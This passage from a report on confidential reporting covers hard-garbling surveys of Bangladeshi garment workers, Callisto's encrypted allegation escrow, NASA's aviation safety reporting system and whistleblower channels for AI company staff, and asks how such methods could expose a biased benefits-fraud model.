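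Some of the evidence that the connection deters people comes from the United States. In 2012, Nik Theodore of the University of Illinois at Chicago organised a telephone survey of 2,004 Latinos in four large counties. Of these, 44% said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime, for fear that officers would ask about their own or other people's immigration status. Among undocumented respondents, the figure was 70%. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and may decide differently after an actual crime.

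In a 2021 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Ricardo Martínez-Schuldt and Daniel Martínez used the US national crime victim survey for 1980 to 2004 to compare reporting before and after metropolitan areas adopted "sanctuary" policies, which limit local cooperation with immigration enforcement. Latino victims of violent crime became more likely to report it after the change. Places that adopted such policies may have been improving relations with migrants in other ways, and the survey recorded ethnicity but not immigration status. The study is still better evidence than the existence of a promise, because it measured whether victims reported crimes.

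British police have no general firewall that keeps victims' details from immigration authorities. In 2020, three police oversight bodies in England and Wales examined how forces shared these details with the Home Office. They recommended that officers stop passing on domestic abuse victims' details when the officers' only concern was the victim's immigration status.

To protect the benefits claimant, a firewall would have to cover the benefits office's main case files as well as its complaints. If the office continued to exchange those files with the immigration authorities, a note of the complaint in the claimant's file could reach them. The claimant would also have to know about the firewall and believe that the next government would keep it. A fully anonymous report avoids these problems.

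### What community counts can and cannot measure

Some community organisations publish their own counts of incidents as well as passing reports to the police. In Germany, RIAS, a federation of research and information centres on antisemitism, takes reports through a website, by telephone and on social media. People can report anonymously in German, English or Russian, and RIAS offers them legal and psychological support. It also gathers incidents from Jewish communities, other organisations and, where possible, the police. FRA recommends involving such groups because they can encourage victims to report and build trust between Jewish communities and the police.

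RIAS recorded 8,627 incidents in 2024, about 77% more than in 2023. As with AI incidents, the count alone cannot show how much of the increase came from more harm, more reporting or better coverage by RIAS's regional offices. A victim survey could help, but FRA's latest survey of Jewish people ended before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza. FRA later consulted 12 Jewish community organisations, some of which reported that incidents had risen by more than 400% since the attacks. Changes in reporting habits are unlikely to explain all of a rise that large, but these figures don't show how much they do explain.

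The sharpest dispute about RIAS is over what it counts. It uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose examples include some statements about Israel. Critics, including the Diaspora Alliance in a 2025 report, object that RIAS has counted political criticism of Israel and that outsiders cannot check many of its entries. RIAS rejects the criticism and regards hostility towards Israel as a common form of antisemitism. Publishing more details would make the entries easier to check, but could identify victims who reported on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.

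Stop AAPI Hate, an American coalition, began collecting reports from Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in March 2020. It had received 3,795 by the end of February 2021, while the FBI recorded fewer than 300 anti-Asian hate crime incidents in all of 2020. The two counts cover different things, since about 68% of the coalition's reports described verbal harassment, much of which is legal in the United States. But 11%, or roughly 420 reports, described physical assault, which is still more than the FBI's total for all anti-Asian hate crimes. The periods differ slightly, and the coalition did not investigate reports as the police would.

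The coalition's count showed that police statistics left out much of what people were experiencing. It cannot give a rate of victimisation, because people who know and support the organisation are more likely to send reports. A charity that collected accounts of stopped benefits could similarly show harm from the fraud model that official figures leave out. It could not work out from those accounts what share of migrants the model had wrongly flagged, and it would need to publish its rules for what counts as a case before the office disputed the total.

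## Harassment reports in Bangladeshi factories and American colleges: protecting the first person to speak

People harassed by a supervisor or professor have a reason to stay silent because the harasser knows them and has power over their wages or grades. This reason matters less after an attack by a stranger. People who accuse the same man can support one another, but the first to speak bears the risk alone until someone else comes forward, and cannot know whether anyone will.

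### Why each victim waits for another

Suppose a factory supervisor harasses three workers, none of whom knows about the others. Each would complain if someone else already had, because a second complaint would make the first more believable. But the first worker to complain would have only her word against the supervisor's, and he could call her a liar or have her dismissed, so nobody complains.

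In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) compare this to the "stag hunt" of game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the other will cooperate. Harassment victims are worse off than the hunters because they may not know who the other victims are, or whether there are any.

Some victims also wait because they are unsure whether what happened was harassment. A student who felt uneasy about a professor's lingering hug may become certain after learning that other students objected to the same thing. The benefits claimant has a similar doubt, since one stopped payment could be an ordinary mistake.

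Ayres and Unkovic cite a survey of American students in which only 7% of those harassed on campus had told a college employee and 35% had told nobody.

Hard garbling and allegation escrows are both meant to reduce the first reporter's risk. Hard garbling lets people say "yes, this happened to me" without leaving a record that proves they said it. An allegation escrow keeps each report sealed until someone else names the same offender.

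### A survey that adds false complaints on purpose

Asking garment workers directly about harassment produced answers that were hard to believe. In one community survey in Bangladesh, 20% of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment and 11% sexual harassment, but only 1% said they had been physically harassed themselves and 0% sexually harassed. Several people can witness the same incident, so the figures need not match, but the gap suggests that many victims kept quiet.

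For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried a different method with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers at two of its plants outside working hours. They surveyed 2,245 people from 112 production teams, or 63% of those they tried to recruit. Most of the others never answered, probably because the factory's list of numbers was out of date. About 81% of the respondents were women, while 93% of the plants' managers were men.

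For each type of harassment, the interviewer read out a list of actions and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them to her against her will in the past year. The list for physical harassment included hitting and tripping, and the list for sexual harassment included sexual remarks, unwanted touching and pressure to meet alone. A worker could answer "yes" without saying which action she meant.

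For 1,069 of the workers, the survey used hard garbling. The system always recorded a "yes" as "yes", but changed about one "no" in five to "yes". Interviewers explained this before asking the questions. A supervisor who got hold of the answers could not tell whether a worker had reported him or the system had changed her answer. The other 1,176 workers answered the same questions without garbling.

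The researchers also tested two other ways to build trust. With 1,220 workers, interviewers first spent extra time chatting about subjects such as family and hobbies. With 656, they left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. These groups overlapped, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of nine combinations. The table compares hard garbling with the standard survey, which used direct questions, included those about the team and had no extra conversation. The researchers removed the artificial complaints from the figures.

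| Harm by the line supervisor in the past year | Workers who reported it in the standard survey | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because few workers reported either in the standard survey. The 1.5% who reported physical harassment were about six people. The percentage-point increases are a better guide, and all three are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

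Neither of the other changes clearly increased reporting. Extra conversation may have encouraged women and discouraged men, perhaps because the interviewers were all women and the men found the small talk suspicious. Not asking for workers' team and supervisor may have increased reports of physical harassment, but the evidence is weak. A channel that only stops asking for identifying details may therefore receive few extra reports, especially if the interviewer already has the person's phone number.

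Hard garbling also increased men's reports of threats by 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for women. The sample of men was small, so the difference is uncertain, but the method seems to help men too.

### Did workers understand the protection?

Respondents averaged fewer than seven years of schooling, and hard garbling needs some explanation, so interviewers asked two questions to check that workers had understood it. 91% answered both correctly. When the researchers counted everyone who got either check question wrong as having answered "no" to the harassment questions, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

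Workers might have responded to the reassuring explanation of the garbling rather than to the garbling itself. The explanation included an assurance that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which was missing from the direct survey. To test this, interviewers later asked everyone, without garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had just been through hard garbling were no more likely to say "yes" than the others, which suggests that they knew the protection had ended. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this test is not conclusive.

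*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, planned for 5,377 workers at three to five factories, that gives all groups more similar assurances. Some workers get a garbling rate of 20% and others 1%. If workers care about how well the noise hides them, the higher rate should produce more reports, although they may value even the slight deniability that 1% provides. Interviewers also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, so that the researchers can check the answers against newspaper reports and see whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen. According to the plan, hard garbling also increased reporting in a community survey and a pilot.

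An older method, randomised response, relies on the respondent to add the noise. In one version, she rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. Many people say "no" even when they roll a 1 or 2. If everyone did this, every "yes" would be a real complaint, and the method would no longer protect the people who complain. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, concluded from theory and laboratory experiments that organisations could not use randomised response systematically, though they report in the abstract of the published version (2024) that it worked better than expected.

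With hard garbling, respondents cannot undo the protection, but they have to trust whoever runs the survey. The interviewer hears the real answer, so the report is confidential but not anonymous. The protection also depends on interviewers following the procedure. One interviewer did not enter the answers as instructed, so the researchers discarded all 101 of that person's interviews.

### Removing the false complaints from the total

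The researchers know what share of "no" answers the system changes, so they can correct for it. Call this share *p*, and let *x* be the share of workers who actually say "yes". The recorded "yes" answers come from everyone who says "yes" and from a share *p* of everyone who says "no". The share recorded as "yes", *y*, is therefore:

y = x + p(1 − x)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

x = (y − p) / (1 − p)

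Suppose the system changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and 28% of recorded answers are "yes". The true share of "yes" answers is (0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 10%. Among 1,000 workers, 100 say "yes" and 900 say "no". The system changes 180 of those 900, so the file contains 280 "yes" answers. Only 100 of them, about 36%, came from workers who said "yes".

That 36% protects the worker. After a direct survey, a supervisor who saw a "yes" beside her name would know that she had complained. After a garbled one, she probably had not. Garbling also gives workers less reason to hide the truth, because a "no" has a one-in-five chance of being recorded as a "yes" anyway. But supervisors have to understand the method too, because one who took every "yes" at face value could punish the 180 workers who had said "no" but were recorded as "yes".

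The formula removes the artificial complaints but cannot count victims who still say "no". "True share" here means the share who said "yes", which may be lower than the share who were harassed.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that, across all the groups that used hard garbling, 13.5% of workers reported threats, 5.7% physical harassment and 7.7% sexual harassment. They also asked workers who reported harassment in the direct survey whether they had used one of the factory's complaint channels. From the answers, they calculated that management would have learned of threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of 1.0% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. That is about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment estimated with hard garbling, and about a sixth of the physical harassment.

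### The price in sample size

Artificial complaints make the estimate less precise. If interviewers ask *n* workers directly, the variance of the estimate (a measure of how far chance can move it) is x(1 − x)/n. If the system decides separately and at random whether to change each "no", the variance is:

y(1 − y) / [n(1 − p)²]

In the example, these come to 0.09/n and 0.315/n. The garbled survey therefore needs 3.5 times as many people for the same precision, or 3,500 workers instead of 1,000. The increase is larger for rarer harms; if only 2% of workers said "yes", a garbled survey would need more than 13 times as many people.

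Boudreau and colleagues reduced the problem by fixing the number of automatic "yes" records in advance. Out of every ten consecutive workers on a list, the system recorded two as "yes" whatever they said, which removed most of the random variation in that number. Under their variance formula, the survey in the example would need only about 1,250 workers.

The more precise method protects workers somewhat less. A supervisor who knew the rule and saw three "yes" records in a batch of ten would know that at least one worker had really complained. The researchers suggest that separate random draws may be better where leaks are a serious danger.

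Even a very large survey would not make one worker's record reliable. In the example, 64% of the recorded complaints are false, so the factory could not fairly discipline a supervisor over one of them. The worker could not use the record to prove that she had complained either, because the method is designed to prevent that.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses to garbled complaints, such as sending a supervisor to a training seminar or doing a more thorough annual review. Mass dismissals would not have been practical at these plants, where at least one surveyed worker reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40%, and physical harassment in 25%.

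Stronger penalties would also give workers more reason to lie, since some might want their supervisor's job. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing workers with and without eight years of schooling, an informal requirement for promotion to supervisor. Hard garbling had no consistently larger effect on those who met the requirement. But a "yes" in this survey only changed a total that went to senior managers. The result could be different if recorded complaints began to affect supervisors' careers.

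### Holding a report until someone else names the same person

A worker who wants the factory to act on her own case must let someone connect her name to it. An allegation escrow delays this. In the version Ayres and Unkovic proposed, a victim gives her report to a trusted intermediary with instructions to release it only if a set number of other people accuse the same person. If that number is two, the intermediary holds the first report until two more arrive, then forwards all three together.

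Someone who deposits a report does not know whether hers is the first or the one that will trigger the release of the others. Secrecy also makes the reports more credible. After a public accusation, an investigator has to consider whether later accusers copied its details or reinterpreted their own memories. If three students separately describe the same kind of hug in sealed reports, they are less likely to have copied one another.

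Ayres and Unkovic expected escrows to be most useful where victims underreport real wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know about it. They thought sexual harassment at universities was a particularly strong candidate. Escrows for other purposes had already produced mixed results. At Yale in 2004, 773 people secretly entered the names of those they wanted to date before graduation, and the system made 856 matches. Nebraska let opponents in civil lawsuits deposit secret settlement offers, but only one of 252 offers led to a settlement, apparently because the other side usually made no offer.

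### How Callisto matches encrypted reports

Callisto, an American non-profit that Jess Ladd founded in 2011, put the idea into practice for sexual assault. Its first version ran on college campuses. According to Data & Society's *Databite No. 56*, when reports matched, the system sent the students' contact details and the name of the accused to the authorities. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger write in a 2026 article on Callisto that expansion was difficult because universities put their reputations ahead of supporting survivors. In October 2023, Callisto launched a national service, Callisto Vault. Anyone with a ".edu" email address can use it, and it does not need a college's cooperation.

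Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, designed a way to find matches without letting the organisation read unmatched reports. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The user enters something that identifies the offender, such as the address of a social media profile.
2. Her browser and a server with a secret key turn the identifier into a long, random-looking string. The server does not learn the identifier, and the same identifier always produces the same string.
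3. From the string, the browser calculates a tag and a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key that locks her entry.
4. The browser sends Callisto the tag, the locked entry and one point on the line, which it encrypts so that only a lawyer working with Callisto can read it. Each user sends a different point.
5. If another user enters the same identifier, the database finds two identical tags. The lawyer uses the two points to work out the line, and so the key, and opens both entries.

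The method works because it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the line starts at the key, 7, and rises by 3 with each step to the right. One user might send the point (2, 13) and another (5, 22). Neither point alone reveals the key, because a line through it could start at any number. Together, they show that the line rises by 9 over three steps, or 3 per step, so it must start at 13 − 6 = 7. The real system uses numbers far too large to guess.

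Each tag depends on the server's secret key as well as the offender's identifier. If it depended only on the identifier, someone who stole the database could calculate the tag for every professor at a college and see which of them had been named. They cannot do this without the key.

After a match, the lawyer, whom Callisto calls a legal options counsellor, contacts each person separately and explains that they can meet each other, go to the police or the college, or do nothing. Each step requires their consent, so a match does not automatically start a complaint. The counsellor learns who they are, so from then on the reports are confidential but no longer anonymous.

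Cryptographers have since proposed stronger versions. One also hides the identity of the accused until enough reports match, and allows false accusations to be traced to their senders. Tracing could deter liars, but it could also frighten honest victims, who would have to trust someone else to judge which reports are false. Other researchers found that attacks on a 2020 design could leak sensitive information. Even if the mathematics is sound, users have to trust the software and the people who run it.

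### What is known about use and matches

According to Callisto's own figures, which Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat, users of the campus version were six times as likely to report an assault and three times as likely to seek support. These figures do not show how much difference Callisto made, because students who look for a reporting website are probably already more willing to report. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger do not give the number of users or matches for either version, so it is hard to judge how often the escrow works as intended.

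A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose an offender has *n* victims and each uses the escrow with probability *q*, independently of the others. A victim who deposits a report will eventually find a match with probability:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

Arrieta and Crivellini Eger cite a 2002 estimate that repeat offenders commit about 91% of sexual assaults at American universities, with an average of nearly six victims each. If an offender has six victims and each has a 10% chance of using the escrow, a depositor has a 41% chance of a match. If each has a 1% chance of using it, the depositor's chance of a match falls to 5%. If the offender has two victims, the depositor's chance of a match equals the chance that the other victim uses the escrow.

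A randomised trial in Bangladesh could provide better evidence. *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers*, a March 2025 policy brief by Boudreau, González-Torres and Chassang, describes a trial in which some factories covered by a worker helpline get access to an escrow and others do not. The researchers trained workers at 167 factories to use the helpline. Calls about non-urgent problems rose by 44%, but calls about urgent ones did not, so publicity alone may do little for the most serious cases. The escrow part of the trial was still running when they wrote. According to *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, a project description by the funder Evidence for Action, the researchers are also surveying workers repeatedly over 12 months, which could reveal effects that helpline calls would miss.

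### Unmatched reports, invented matches and false reassurance

An escrow could reduce the number of complaints that anyone acts on. A student who would otherwise have complained alone might deposit a sealed report and wait for a match that never comes. Ayres and Unkovic recognise this danger and would encourage depositors to complain directly, which they could do at any time. This protects students who are willing to complain alone, but the escrow is mainly intended for students who are unwilling to do so.

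In the factory survey, when at least one respondent in a team reported a given harm, the chance that another did too was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases.

The estimates probably overstate how isolated victims are, because they rest on an average of seven workers per team, while the full teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of a whole team had experienced sexual harassment, that would be about four people, typically under two supervisors. An escrow open to the whole team would have a better chance of finding a second victim, if enough victims used it. Some supervisors would still have only one victim, and a factory needs a way to act on her complaint.

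Sealed reports prevent a stranger from copying an accusation, but two friends can still invent a match by agreeing on a story and depositing it separately. To guard against this, Callisto has the counsellor check each report before putting anyone in touch, and a match leads to a conversation, not a punishment. The ".edu" requirement makes fake accounts harder to create, and one-use anonymous tokens could limit repeat reports without revealing names. None of these measures would stop two real students from lying together, though an investigation might.

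The accused can also misuse the system. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media details, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. If the software introduced matched users automatically, it would give the assailant a victim's details, so the counsellor has to check both reports first. Callisto also refuses attachments because people have uploaded terabytes of data to drive up its costs. Honest users therefore cannot store photographs or messages with their written accounts.

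A sealed report may make victims feel safer than they are. It does not stop the offender, and two people who complain together can still lose their jobs or face a defamation suit. Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, says "We are not a reporting tool" and presents the written log mainly as a way for survivors to get the experience out of their heads. The log is time-stamped, so it could also serve as evidence later. Sealed reports can also falsely reassure colleges, because they do not appear in complaint figures. The campus version partly addressed this by giving administrators periodic totals of unreported assaults.

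### When the accused is an AI system

An escrow can match two workers' reports when both name the same supervisor. Two benefit claimants are unlikely to name the same model, because they may not know that one exists and the office may change versions between their cases. Matching by model would therefore leave most reports sealed. The escrow would have to use details in claimants' letters, such as the office, the type of decision and the date. Someone with access to the office's records could later find out which cases involved the same model and, if the developer had sold it to several offices, connect reports that the escrow had kept apart.

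Matching on such broad details makes a match easier to find but less informative. Two independent accusations against one supervisor are strong evidence, but a large office stops many payments, often for good reason, so two stopped payments there in the same month are weak evidence. The threshold would have to depend on how many such reports would arrive even if the model were working properly, and on whether they come disproportionately from one group.

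Isolated victims should be less of a problem. If a model wrongly flagged 1,000 migrants and only 1% of them used the escrow, the escrow would still receive about ten reports. It could also publish the number of sealed reports about an office, to encourage honest claimants by showing them that they were not alone. But this would give up some of the protection that secrecy provides against copied reports.

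The organisation using a model can retaliate against people who report harm. The benefits office could order another check on the claimant or pass information to the immigration authorities. An employee whose work is scored by software has the same reason to fear the employer as a garment worker has to fear a supervisor. The model's developer usually has less power over the people harmed, unless they are customers whose accounts it can close. The escrow therefore has to keep names from the organisation using the model above all, so the benefits office should not run it.

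Hard garbling would need a carefully chosen question, such as "Was the decision to stop your payment wrong?", where it could hide who answered "yes". It would hide nothing from the office if the question were "Was your payment stopped?", because the office already knows whose payments it stopped. A charity could ask the first question of random samples of migrants and citizens whose payments had stopped, correct both totals with the formula and compare them. It would need larger samples than for a direct survey, but a recorded "yes" would not prove that a claimant had accused the office.

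The escrow is more useful for a claimant who wants the payment back, but benefit appeals have deadlines. A report that stays sealed for a year waiting for a match may open long after the claimant has lost the right to appeal. The escrow would need to show claimants the deadline when they deposit a report and put them in touch with an adviser before it passes, even if no one else has come forward.

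## Confidential reports by insiders: pilots, railway workers and AI company staff

A caseworker who checks a fraud model's referrals every day might notice that it refers migrants more often than citizens, which a benefits claimant cannot see. Staff may also know which version of the model was running and what their managers had heard about it, as few claimants would. But the office pays the caseworkers' wages, and some of them may have stopped payments when they should have questioned the referral, so they would have to admit their own mistakes to report the model's.

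Pilots were in a similar position in the 1970s, and American aviation found a way to get them to report.

### How a pilot's report reaches NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report such near misses. Many were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over handling the reports.

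The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an event on a form and gives a name and telephone number in a separate part of it.
2. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read the report. They may call the sender if something is unclear.
3. NASA returns the part with the name to the sender, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also removes other details that could identify the sender.
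4. NASA adds many of the descriptions to a public database, alerts the FAA or manufacturers to urgent hazards, and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.
5. If the FAA learns of the event in some other way and finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can produce the stamped slip to avoid a fine or suspension.

An ASRS report is confidential at first, because NASA needs the reporter's name to call back. Once NASA has returned the slip with that name, it can no longer tell anyone who sent the report.

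The protection applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had not committed another violation in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record that a violation took place. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Wei and Heim write that ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, roughly 40,000 a year, and has revealed hazards that no other source had. They attribute its success to the fact that NASA has no power over airlines, names are removed from reports, the use of reports for enforcement is limited, and the industry helped design the system. It is hard to say which of these matters most, because all four were introduced at about the same time. NASA says the system has never exposed a sender's identity.

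The slip also gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which benefit claimants and most victims of hate crime lack. A pilot who suspects that a controller saw the mistake has more reason to write to NASA than one whose mistake nobody noticed, so the database probably overrepresents errors that others can see.

Other aviation reports carry less risk for the sender. Few people would blame a pilot for hitting a bird, for example, and in their longer paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's wildlife database and added information to another 7%, which suggests that it is worth asking several groups about the same events. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

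### Why so few railways joined

The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for the railways by creating the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and NASA receives those reports too. The railway system has been far less successful. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

Any pilot can report to NASA without the airline's consent. A railway worker can use the close call system only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator and the unions, in which it promises not to discipline people for what they report. The FAA controls pilots' licences, so it can remove much of the risk of reporting by itself. Train drivers have most to fear from their employer, so a regulator's promise is of little use to them if the railway can still dismiss them.

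After a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railways said they would join the federal system for confidential reports of close calls. Talks then stalled because the companies wanted to be able to punish workers who repeatedly reported the same kind of mistake, while the unions wanted fuller protection. The companies had a point, since a driver who passes three stop signals is dangerous even if he reports each one, and ASRS has a similar limit in its five-year rule. But workers who cannot tell whether a report will protect them have good reason not to send one. In 2024, Norfolk Southern and BNSF began trials that covered only some of their employees.

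A confidential channel for AI company staff would face the same difficulty if it depended on each company's consent. Wei and Heim think it would face others too. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Labour unions, which help run one of the FAA's other programmes, barely exist in the industry. Close cooperation like that between the FAA and airlines could also give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

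### Learning from mistakes and punishing them

Pilots report to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them, but the family of someone who died in a crash may want the pilot punished. Wei and Heim call these aims safety learning and accountability. The table shows why one system can rarely serve both.

| Design choice | To learn from mistakes | To hold someone responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | A body with no power to punish | A regulator |
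| Who decides whether to report | The person who saw the event | The law, which obliges companies to report |
| Which events matter | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| What happens to names | The receiving body hides or removes them | Investigators usually know them |
| What follows | Warnings and shared lessons | Investigations and penalties |

The threat of punishment deters honest reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. But publicity and penalties can prevent harm. They also cite research that found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average.

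Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for near misses and serious accidents, as in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects near misses, while airlines must report serious accidents to the authorities. The division works well partly because near misses are so common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital could therefore promise leniency for most reports without excusing anyone for a death.

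This line is harder to draw in a benefits office. If a caseworker spots a wrong referral and keeps the payment going, that is a near miss, and the office could safely promise not to punish anyone who reports it. A stopped payment is closer to an accident, because someone has already been harmed, and a promise of leniency could deprive the claimant of an explanation and compensation. The office could still protect the caseworker from dismissal while requiring managers to reopen the claim, since it can repay the claimant without punishing anyone.

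Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if it expects them to reflect badly on its own work. They also found that most industrial safety reporting systems do not accept reports of rights violations. Many people would describe a model that singles out migrants as violating their rights, so a copy of ASRS would need a wider remit before it could take the caseworker's report.

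### Three channels for AI company staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn about the risks of advanced AI. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were legal. California's general law, for example, protects employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company (Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

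The signatories wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching a company's board, regulators and an independent body. AI staff now have at least three channels that accept anonymous reports.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who can learn the sender's identity | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office whistleblower tool, opened November 2025 | People with a professional link to providers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Nobody, if the sender stays anonymous; otherwise three members of staff, who need consent to share it with third parties | EU whistleblower law, since 2 August 2026, for people whose employment it covers |
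| New York Attorney General's portal, opened 2019 | Anyone with relevant inside knowledge | Nobody, if the sender stays anonymous | State labour law, which covers current and former employees and many independent contractors |
| Internal channels under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of the largest developers whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Nobody, if the channel works as the law intends | A ban on retaliation and the right to sue |

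The AI Office enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. Its whistleblower tool is open to contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Hate crime victims often stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. Deadlines at least give insiders a date by which they can demand a reply.

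An engineer in California can use the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool but would not get EU protection from retaliation. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), makes this point and advises insiders to consult a lawyer before reporting. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, advised the AI Office on the tool. It thought the confidentiality promises looked strong but could not check how well they worked in practice.

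Members of the public get less protection. The European Commission requires their names and contact details in its *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which it describes as "not an anonymous reporting channel". The Commission says its staff need these details to assess and handle a complaint. Yet its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets insiders answer follow-up questions without giving a name, so the technology for anonymous complaints already exists. The benefits claimant probably could not use either tool, because the claimant does not work with the model's provider and the public tool accepts complaints only about systems that the AI Office alone supervises.

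In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert urging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes the alert as open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and not aimed at a particular company. Her office's whistleblower portal launched on 2 October 2019, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). The office said then that it was the first American government agency to let whistleblowers send documents and exchange messages untraceably. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures, which will give insiders more breaches to report. James has also set up a unit to enforce the act, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target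 scams and privacy threats* (2026).

California's SB 53 gives the narrowest protection. Large developers must offer an internal process for anonymous reports, update the sender every month on any investigation, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. But the act protects only employees who work on critical safety risks, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, in circumstances such as an AI-assisted biological attack. An engineer who discovered that a model was wrongly flagging thousands of migrants would have to rely on other laws.

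### Do staff know about these channels and trust them?

The available evidence, most of it from campaigners, suggests that many AI company staff do not understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. AIWI's *AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. A large share did not know or understand the internal system. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not give the number of interviews or any percentages, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

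Staff also find it hard to judge a reporting system they cannot read about. When AIWI began a campaign for openness in 2025, five of the six AI companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI Companies*. Only OpenAI had, after a public dispute over agreements that barred former staff from criticising the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that some companies have since published policies and supported SB 53, while AIWI says another sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

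Besides formal retaliation, insiders may fear damage to their reputations. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for this reason. Workers can report such concerns through an anonymous channel, but colleagues then lose the chance to discuss them while the decision is still open.

AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey of employees at six leading companies, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. The design shows how awkward it is to protect respondents while excluding impostors. AIWI promises respondents that it collects no metadata, meaning information about how and when someone uses the site. It also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion to spot fake responses, and asks questions that only staff at these companies are likely to answer correctly.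 The promise may cover only technical details such as internet addresses, but a nervous employee who reads both statements could reasonably abandon the survey.

Many insiders take their concerns to journalists instead. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. The count includes only public cases, so it cannot show how many people used official channels successfully and quietly. Insiders in other industries usually raise concerns inside the company first. AIWI cites American financial regulators, who found that three-quarters of the whistleblowers they paid rewards to had first raised the matter with their employer.

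### The dismissals at OpenAI

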